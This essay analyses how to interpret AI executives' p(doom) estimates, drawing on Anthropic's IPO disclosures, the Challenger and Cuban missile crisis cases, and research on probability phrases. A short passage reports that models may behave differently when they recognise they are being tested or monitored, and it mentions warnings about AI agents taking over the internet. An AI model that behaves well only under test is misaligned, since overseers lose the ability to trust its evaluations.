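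Insiders also know how quickly the next models are coming and how far the safety work has progressed. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Someone who knows the training schedule can judge the likelihood of this much better than someone who has only read the prospectus.

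It is less clear how much of this knowledge bears on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI researchers have special knowledge of that risk. AI would probably cause extinction only if someone built a far more capable system, the system acted against people, and everyone's attempts to stop it failed. Insiders' biggest advantage is in judging how soon someone will build such a system, and company leaders have forecast AI progress better than other groups. Tests on today's models give only indirect evidence of how a much more capable one would behave. AI executives have no special insight into how well governments would respond to an emergency.

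Insiders' own tests can also mislead them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic finds it hard to assess models that behave unexpectedly and are aware of being monitored. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results will make testers more confident in its safety than they should be.

Inside knowledge is therefore most useful for predictions about the near future. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. His company may already have been training or testing models relevant to that prediction, whereas nobody can test the models of 2050. Paul Christiano also warned that month of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm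 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If Amodei or Christiano had given a probability of extinction by 2100, their access would have given outsiders less reason to defer to them.

### How far a statement should move a listener

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has internal evidence that would make most people who saw it much more worried. The chief executive then gives a high p(doom). How much this should change the outsider's estimate depends on how likely the executive was to give a high number if the company has such evidence, and how likely if it doesn't.

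Imagine 100 such companies, of which 20 have alarming evidence. If an executive with alarming evidence gives a high number with probability 0.6, 12 of those 20 will do so. If an executive without alarming evidence gives one with probability 0.3, so will 24 of the other 80. That makes 36 executives with high numbers, of whom 12, or 33%, have alarming evidence. The result changes a lot with the second probability:

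| Probability of a high number if the evidence is alarming | Probability of a high number if it is not | The outsider's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |

In the last row, the executive is equally likely to give a high number whatever the evidence, so an outsider who hears the number learns nothing about the evidence.

Even in the first row, the outsider shouldn't simply adopt the executive's number, which may have been 25%. Suppose the outsider would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the internal evidence were alarming and at 2% if it weren't. Before the executive speaks, the outsider sees a 20% chance of alarming evidence, so the outsider's estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. It rises to about 4.7% if the chance of alarming evidence becomes 33%, and to 6.8% if it becomes 60%.

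A change in an executive's estimate can be more informative than the estimate itself. When Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 25% in September 2025, people who already knew his view learned little about Anthropic's latest tests. If he had raised his estimate to 40% after a new model finished training, they would have had good reason to ask what he had seen.

### Marketing or costly admission?

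Critics have long accused Anthropic of talking up the danger of AI for its own benefit. The accusation became more pointed after Hubinger posted his figure, with the company's share sale approaching.

David Sacks, an investor who wants the United States to win the AI race, accuses Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Others who share his view suspect the company wants regulation that would keep competitors out. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether the warnings are hype meant to attract investment, but doesn't try to settle the question. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk about extinction conveniently lets them avoid talking about the harm AI already does. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, thinks the danger is real but accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving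 AI while boasting to investors that it gives the company a "competitive advantage".

Anthropic's defenders can reply that such admissions hurt the company. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and pointed out that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity. Sacks said that the share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Jacob Coxon's claims. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports that in November opponents of the sale petitioned against it and critics complained that the company had retreated on its promises about regulation. If those critics are right, it is harder to argue that Anthropic spreads fear to get regulation.

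The sale doesn't settle the dispute. The day before trading began, Blakeley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us* that Anthropic would offer 825 million shares at about $70 to $78 each. Direct Message News reports that it sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. The warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, but that doesn't mean they attracted any, since investors had other reasons to want shares in a leading AI company. Amodei was reportedly going to sell about $250 million of his own shares, so he stood to gain from a high price. This supports the marketing charge only if the warnings raised the price.

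In the example above, the marketing charge is in effect that Anthropic's executives would give high numbers whatever their internal evidence showed, as in the last row of the table. The reply is that hardly anyone would make such a damaging admission without a reason, as in the first row. But a damaging admission is informative only if making it is a worse choice for an executive with reassuring evidence than for one with alarming evidence. That condition plausibly holds up to a point, because an executive who hides alarming evidence risks lawsuits and disgrace if something goes wrong.

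A sincere executive's number can still be weak evidence about what a company has found, though both sides tend to treat sincerity as the main issue. Chivers reports that Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. People who start a company for that reason would probably give a high number even if its tests had gone fairly well. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the tests went badly, and that the probability of a founder giving a high number is 0.6 if they did and 0.5 if they went fairly well. Hearing a high number should then raise the outsider's 20% only to 23%. A high number would be stronger evidence if it came from someone who had spent years playing down the danger.

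Sincerity matters more for predicting what executives will do. If Amodei really believes 25%, he should be willing to give up a good deal of money to reduce the risk, whereas he may give up nothing if the number is marketing. Outsiders can therefore learn more about his sincerity from costly decisions than from further statements. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry agreeing to them. Anthropic would have given up little under the proposal unless its rivals also slowed down.

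The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence for a different reason. American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose the risks to investors, so lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it gives no probability. It could truthfully have written this whether or not its latest tests were alarming.

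The length of the warnings is not a good guide to the danger either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it first sold shares, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list also includes Amodei's reputation. Readers can learn more from the specific test results in the prospectus, because those are evidence about the models whatever the company's motives for publishing them.

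### The space shuttle

NASA's space shuttle is a useful comparison because investigators later worked out how accurate the insiders' estimates had been. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

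The managers had better evidence available. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials objected that the shuttle, unlike those rockets, carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they were describing the shuttle's actual chance of success or the chance it ought to have.

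Warning signs didn't change the managers' minds either. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials reasoned that the seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, and called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected the seal to erode at all. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, which is unsafe even if the bridge is still standing.

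*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a later NASA study, combined a detailed model of the shuttle with knowledge from 30 years of flights and found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of the study that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. By any of these figures, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low, and the managers' 1 in 100,000 was about ten thousand times too low.

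The Challenger accident alone was strong evidence against the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. A first loss on the 25th flight is nearly 800 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. But the accident can't show that the engineers were too optimistic, because a first loss on that flight is almost exactly as likely if the risk is 1 in 10. NASA could reach the 1 in 10 figure only after it learned how the shuttle could fail, partly by losing Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

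Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis in 1985 would have put the risk of Challenger's last flight at about a fifth of its true level, because some dangers were unknown or underrated. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the analysis would have given about 1 in 50. That is far too low, but it is 2,000 times the managers' figure and would have been a good reason to hesitate before putting a schoolteacher on board. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that NASA had stopped making such analyses during the Apollo moon programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and might worry the public.

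The managers' number was very informative about the managers, though almost worthless as evidence about the shuttle. Feynman suggested that they may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or that they may have believed the figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Before Challenger's last flight, an outsider who knew the number and the record of earlier rockets could have concluded that one of these explanations was true.

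Working close to the technology didn't guarantee a good estimate. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the risk from those engines alone at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at a NASA centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's staff gave the lowest estimate, which is a reason to be more suspicious of a low estimate from an AI company than of one from an outsider, though three estimates don't establish a general rule.

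The shuttle engineers' estimates were much more accurate than the managers', but this is only weak support for trusting AI researchers' numbers. The engineers could examine cracked turbine blades and count failed rockets, while nobody has a record of AI systems that did or didn't cause extinction. The comparison also fails because NASA's managers gave a much lower number than the people who worked on the machine, whereas Amodei's 25% is no lower than Hubinger's "more than 10%", though it covers a broader outcome. Feynman's case is closer to the one Coxon describes, in which executives sound calmer in public than the people around them do in private.

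### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for nearly two weeks. Like extinction by AI, nuclear war between them had never happened, so nobody could calculate the odds from past cases. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even.

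Kennedy's advisers saw much the same secret intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis but reached very different estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Nye (2012), in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, recalls a 1987 meeting at which Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, put the probability at perhaps 1 in 50, and Douglas Dillon, the former treasury secretary, said he had thought it was about zero. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought it was about 1%, according to *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford course handout by the engineer Martin Hellman.

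It is also unclear whether they were estimating the same event. Hellman notes that some of the statements he collected could refer to a conventional war or a full-scale nuclear one. As with p(doom), people have repeated Kennedy's number more carefully than the event it describes. In KUNC's *Lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the political scientist Graham Allison says that Kennedy estimated the chances of "war". In a later interview with the Harvard Gazette, he describes the same estimate as being about nuclear war, and agrees with it.

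The origin of Kennedy's number is also doubtful. Hellman traces it to a 1965 book by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, and Allison told KUNC that Kennedy made the estimate after the crisis. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, criticises Sorensen and other loyal aides for uncritically promoting a flattering and partly false version of events. Avoiding a war looks more impressive if the war was likely, so Sorensen might have been glad to print a high number whether the danger was high or not. This is essentially the marketing charge against Anthropic. But Hellman also cites a report that Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. People rarely do that for show, so it suggests he was seriously worried at the time.

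Historians have since learned that the danger was greater than Kennedy's advisers knew. The abstract of Allison's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* mentions about 100 short-range Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba, which the local commander could have launched without further codes from Moscow. Hellman adds that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and that one captain came close to using his. McNamara rated the risk much higher after he learned in the 1990s that nuclear weapons had already reached Cuba. The advisers' estimates were low partly because they lacked facts that only the other side knew. An AI executive is in a similar position with competitors, whose unreleased models and safety tests may matter as much as the executive's own.

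Even so, historians haven't agreed on the odds. The Harvard Gazette (2007) reports that historians put them between one in three and even, but this is exactly Kennedy's range, so they may have repeated it. Bernstein thinks the crisis could too easily have become an all-out nuclear war and lists several near misses that neither leader controlled, but he gives no probability. Bundy still thought in 1989 that the risk had been fairly small because both leaders understood what a nuclear war would mean, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. An author named Voorhees has defended a similar view, according to History News Network. When a Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was furious and Kennedy chose not to retaliate, which Voorhees takes as evidence that both were determined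 to avoid nuclear war.

The peaceful ending doesn't settle the argument, because it favours Dillon's estimate of about zero over even odds by only two to one. Decades of research have uncovered many facts about the crisis, but people who know them still disagree about the probability.

The estimates nevertheless revealed a good deal about the people who held them. Nye writes that Dillon was willing to push the Soviets harder and take more risks than McNamara because he didn't see how the crisis could lead to nuclear war. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also thought the risk was low, and complained that the United States had let the Soviet Union off too easily. Kennedy worried more about losing control and chose a more cautious course than some of his advisers wanted. Someone who knew only these men's estimates, and not which was accurate, could have guessed fairly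 well who would argue for an invasion.

AI executives' estimates may predict their conduct less well than Kennedy's. He could reduce the danger by making a deal with Khrushchev, but an executive who stops building can't make competitors stop. Outsiders can do more with an executive's estimate, though. Kennedy's appeared in print three years after the crisis, too late for anyone to use it to influence his decisions, whereas executives such as Amodei have given theirs while their companies are still deciding what to build.

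## Does a number mislead people more than a phrase does?

Demis Hassabis objects that a p(doom) would imply precision that isn't there. His objection is a prediction about how listeners will understand the number. American intelligence analysts have argued about the same danger for decades. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a warning in a leading intelligence textbook against using numbers because they may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". But people who avoid numbers usually use phrases instead, and listeners can misunderstand those too. Researchers have tested how people understand both, though mostly on subjects such as climate change and unemployment.

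### What people take a phrase to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence officers reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he and his colleagues had meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him. One had meant about 20 to 80, and another 80 to 20.

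He tried to solve the problem with a chart that gave each phrase a number. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. His first version had 11 phrases, but he cut it to five because analysts' evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that even five gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of getting everyone to use the chart.

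Kent's approach allowed for an answer like Hassabis's. If analysts could not estimate the odds of something important, he wanted them to call it "possible", without any adjective, so that readers would prepare for it. He noted that scientists sometimes define the word as "non-zero probability", which is close to how Hassabis describes the risk from AI. Sam Altman's "very low" would not fit this use because it estimates the odds.

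Readers may attach odds to a word that the writer meant to leave open. In a survey of analysts and policy officers published by the CIA, both groups most often took "possibly" to mean 50%, although only about half the answers were within ten points of that. Some people may have answered 50% because they had no idea. "Could", the word Jacob Coxon used in his warning about extinction, also most often meant 50%. People agreed much more on "unlikely", which about four in five put within ten points of 20%.

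A misunderstood phrase may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to Friedman and colleagues, America's military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

### Adding numbers to the phrases

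The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a definition for each of its probability phrases. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases as the panel intends. They asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences, most taken unchanged from the panel's 2007 report, and estimate the probability the panel had in mind.

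When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%. Some of these readers could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, but this helped only a little. Printing the range next to the phrase in every sentence worked better, and lowered the median to 17%. The printed range was below 10%, so many people still gave an estimate outside it.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. One group saw the IPCC's sentences with its table of definitions, and the other saw them with the range printed beside each phrase.

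| Phrase | What the panel means | Estimates that matched, definitions in a separate table | Estimates that matched, range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range in the sentence helped most with the extreme phrases, though most estimates were still wrong. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that one of the researchers said people's opinions affected how they read the phrases. But the Illinois study found no consistent sign of this when it compared people's answers with their attitudes to climate change.

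The panel's definitions may be part of the problem, since they don't match ordinary speech. Budescu and other colleagues based new definitions on how Americans use the phrases and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's.

If people understand "very low" the way they understand "very unlikely", some of those who heard Altman's answer will have imagined a much larger risk than he meant. The severity of the outcome may make this worse. *Lost in translation?*, a study of how people in different countries read the panel's phrases, cites experiments in which people took a phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome. However, that paper is about climate change, and nobody in these studies was reading about extinction. People who already think the danger is imaginary might instead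 take "very low" to mean zero.

The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so even readers who know the definitions can't tell whether it refers to a 1-in-200 chance of extinction or a 1-in-200-million chance.

### Do people distrust a range?

An executive can reduce false precision by giving a range, but may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

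In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The range barely affected trust. People's average score for trust in the number was 4.52 without any caveat, 4.31 with the range, and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two scores is small enough to be chance. The verbal caveat also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, but the range did not. When the researchers combined all four online experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, but by much less than the verbal caveat did.

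In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real news article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they didn't trust the number or the statisticians any less.

In the experiments, adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem less certain, so an executive who says "my estimate is 10%" may not have warned anybody that the figure is uncertain. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no clear difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the width with. If a range is very wide, it may help to say so.

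AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from the research that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is a fair summary for official statistics, but a p(doom) is a forecast, and its range is usually far wider. The top of the BBC's range was about a tenth higher than the bottom, while the top of the 10% to 25% range attributed to Dario Amodei is two and a half times the bottom.

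Research on forecasts and risks gives more reason for caution. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older research on ranges for environmental health risks. Across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants thought ranges made the government seem honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought they made it seem dishonest or incompetent.

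An executive who gives a wide range may lose some people's trust, but that isn't evidence that the range misleads them. People should rely less on a very uncertain estimate, and a single number that makes them more confident in it is more likely to mislead them than a range is.

### What forecasts lose when phrases replace numbers

A number could be clearer than a phrase without being more informative. If forecasters can't tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance, a vague phrase that covers both loses no information. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included who would win Russia's presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

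The researchers sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, much as a phrase would, and replaced each forecast with its category's midpoint. With three equal categories, a forecast of 5% becomes about 17%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises about elevenfold, from 0.0025 to about 0.028. If it does happen, the rounded forecast scores better, so rounding would improve accuracy overall if people's low forecasts were usually too low.

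In fact, rounding made the forecasts worse. The table gives the median increase in error across the questions.

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 142% | 55% | 10% |

The best forecasters lost the most because their numbers contained the most information. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about "false precision" can be justified, but that vague phrases discard what the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters believe.

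A carefully defined set of phrases can preserve most of the information in a forecast. Using seven equal categories reduced most people's accuracy very little, and the official American intelligence scale, which has seven unequal ones, reduced even superforecasters' accuracy by only about 2% at the median. But the calculation assumes that readers know exactly which range each phrase stands for, and the climate experiments show that they usually don't.

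In the researchers' test, the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 equal categories of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. On this evidence, an executive would struggle to defend the difference between 10% and 12%. For forecasts below about 14%, precision clearly helped only the superforecasters. Rounding those forecasts to a single number raised the superforecasters' error by 32%, but made forecasts across the whole group slightly more accurate at the median.

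Friedman and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for long-range questions. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and no question took years to settle. Precision helped with both the shorter and the longer questions in the tournament, but that is little evidence that it helps with forecasts of extinction within ten years. Nobody can check whether an executive's 10% is any better than a phrase that covers 5% to 20%. The study does undermine the claim that numbers based on personal judgment are always falsely precise, because its forecasters, like the executives, had no formula.

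### How the question changes the answer

People's own estimates of the risk of extinction depend greatly on how researchers ask for them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of college graduates, a new answer format and a few examples of rare events lowered the median estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the difference had surprised the organisers, and that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied".

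The institute has since planned research on better ways to ask. A commenter in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests giving less weight to forecasters who understand small probabilities poorly. That might help in a tournament, but an interviewer can't test a chief executive before asking for a p(doom). The usual request for a percentage may also encourage a higher answer, because anyone who wants to say "1 in 10,000" has to convert it to 0.01%.

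A more recent survey shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of format. In 2026, the audience at a Harvard event chose from a list of ranges to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who wrote in their own number in 2023 gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the list of ranges as one possible reason for the gap. But the audience had also chosen to attend the event, the question was worded slightly differently, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

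The form of a number also affects how people react to someone else's estimate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". It recommends giving both, and explaining that a treatment with a 5% success rate will work for five out of every 100 people. Extinction is harder to explain this way because it would kill everyone, so a listener who takes a 10% p(doom) to mean 10 deaths among every 100 people has misunderstood it.

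### How the public heard "10%"

Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026 shows what can happen when millions of people hear an insider's p(doom), though it was not an experiment. Axios reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such warnings "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment", and pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This was a journalist's reading of the public mood, not backed by a poll of what people thought the number meant.

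Even if Axios was right, it isn't obvious that these people misunderstood Hubinger. He wrote that he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Suppose an engineer says of a new aircraft, "Nobody has flown this design before, and I think there's a 10% chance it will crash." The 10% is not a measurement, but the engineer's uncertainty gives passengers little reason to board, and one who refuses has understood the engineer well enough.

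The passenger's mistake would be to believe that the engineer had tested the aircraft and counted the crashes. This matters because a few safe flights should change a guess of 10% much more than a measured 10%. Shendruk thinks Hubinger's figure encourages this sort of mistake because it sounds scientific and gives the impression that he "knows something we don't". Hubinger wrote "I personally think" just before the number, but she may be right if readers overlook those words as easily as they overlook "estimated".

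#### What changed in the retelling

Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's deadline, "within the next decade", at the start of her article, but a few paragraphs later she describes his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030". Alyson Shontell of Fortune made the same change. Both may have confused his deadline with Coxon's, since the two sound alike.

Shendruk's table of famous people's estimates contains other changes. She defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10% to 25%, although he gave his 25% for things going "really, really badly". She lists Elon Musk at 10% to 30%, while other reports put his upper figure at 20%. She lists Altman at ">0%", which replaces his "very low" with a number that doesn't indicate a low probability.

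Her article warns readers not to trust these figures, so she had no reason to exaggerate them. Similar errors probably happen whenever people repeat a number in a hurry. Anne Marthe van der Bles, who led the research on trust, told the Nuffield Foundation that uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes" (*Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*).

These accounts of Hubinger's post kept the 10% but changed the deadline attached to it. Kent's office had a similar worry when it had to guess how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. It printed a warning in red across the tables, in case somebody separated them from the cautions in the text.

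### A clearer way to answer

An executive can't print a warning across a television interview, but can put the most important qualifications in the same sentence as the number. For example, an executive might say:

> "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI will kill most people by the end of 2036, and I could defend anything from 3% to 25%. The range is very wide because this is my judgment and nobody has measured the risk. My main worry is that we can't reliably tell whether a very capable system is hiding its aims. If we could, my estimate would be much lower."

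The outcome needs to be specific because people can misjudge a probability when the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about sea level rising by four metres. The sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not fully explain the gap. "Doom" is vaguer than either event, and listeners who hear only that word must guess whether the speaker means extinction.

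A calendar year is safer than "within the next decade", which people can misread as "by the end of this decade". It also still means the same thing when somebody quotes the answer years later.

In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, giving a range without a best guess reduced trust in the number, but giving both did not. An executive who has no best guess can still give a range, but shouldn't invent a best guess to gain trust. The width of the range should reflect the evidence. Budescu and colleagues found that readers who saw narrower ranges beside a phrase also became more definite about what the phrase meant, so an artificially narrow range would give readers false confidence.

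For estimates below 1%, a frequency such as "1 in 1,000" is easier to read than a decimal percentage. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing risks with different denominators, such as 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. An executive comparing these risks could say "5 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000" instead.

When forecasters give their reasons, listeners can judge whether the uncertainty comes from poor data, poor understanding or decisions that people haven't made yet. Budescu and colleagues recommend that the climate panel explain this for its most important forecasts, and say how much the uncertainty could shrink with more research. Listeners can't observe whether the chance of extinction from AI was really 10%, but if the reasons include whether researchers will learn to detect hidden aims in AI systems, they may later be able to check whether that happened.

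Executives who prefer phrases can attach a number to them, as in "unlikely, by which I mean 5% to 15%". Kent noticed that "unlikely" alone can make even a 30% chance of something important sound too small to worry about.

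## Does refusing a number hide more than a hedged estimate would?

Listeners learn from what an answer rules out. An executive who sincerely gives a p(doom) of 25% can't privately believe 2% or 90%. Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% excludes the same two figures. Listeners also know roughly what his range refers to, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him describing an outcome in which "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman's "very low" excludes high figures but fits anything from one in a million to several per cent, and Demis Hassabis's "non-zero" excludes only zero.

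The table shows whether an executive with a given private credence could honestly give each answer.

| Private credence | "25%" | "10–25%" | "Very low" | "Non-zero" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15% | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| 25% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | No | No | No | Yes |

"Very low" is a less useful guide to decisions than Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, because it has no lower limit. A precaution that removes a 10% risk is worth 100,000 times as much as one that removes a one-in-a-million risk of the same disaster, so ratios between probabilities matter more for decisions than differences in percentage points. "Very low" is narrower only in percentage points. If it means anything below 10%, it covers ten points, while Amodei's range covers 15.

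People can also catch out an executive who gives a number. If the executive publicly puts the risk at 25% but wrote 2% in a memo that leaks, the public will know that the 25% was insincere. If the executive's estimate rises to 40%, they have to announce the change or repeat a figure they no longer believe. An executive who says "non-zero" avoids both problems, because the answer is true whether they think the risk is one in a million or 90%. Only a proof that catastrophe is impossible could show it to be wrong.

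Hassabis has gone a little further than "non-zero", saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the risk is also "probably non-negligible", which he called "pretty sobering". "Non-negligible" has no exact threshold, but someone who put the risk at one in a million would be unlikely to use it.

### How listeners could work out a withheld number

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding information can be pointless if listeners are suspicious enough. Suppose each executive's private p(doom) is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 25%. They all want to seem unworried and can prove what they believe. If nobody gave a number, listeners would assume that each executive held the average, about 10%, so an executive who holds 1% would do better to say so.

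Once those executives have spoken, the silent ones have estimates of either 5% or 25%, so listeners raise their assumption to 15%. Now anyone at 5% has a reason to speak too. Once they do, only the executives at 25% are still silent, so listeners can work out their number. Economists call this unravelling.

The same reasoning applies to ranges. An executive whose estimate was 10% would say "10%" rather than "10% to 25%", so a suspicious listener would assume the true estimate was at the top of any range. Such a listener would take "non-zero" to mean that catastrophe is almost certain. Hardly anyone interprets Hassabis's "non-zero" that way, so at least one assumption in the argument must be false.

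Real listeners may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should report everything above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a sender says nothing.

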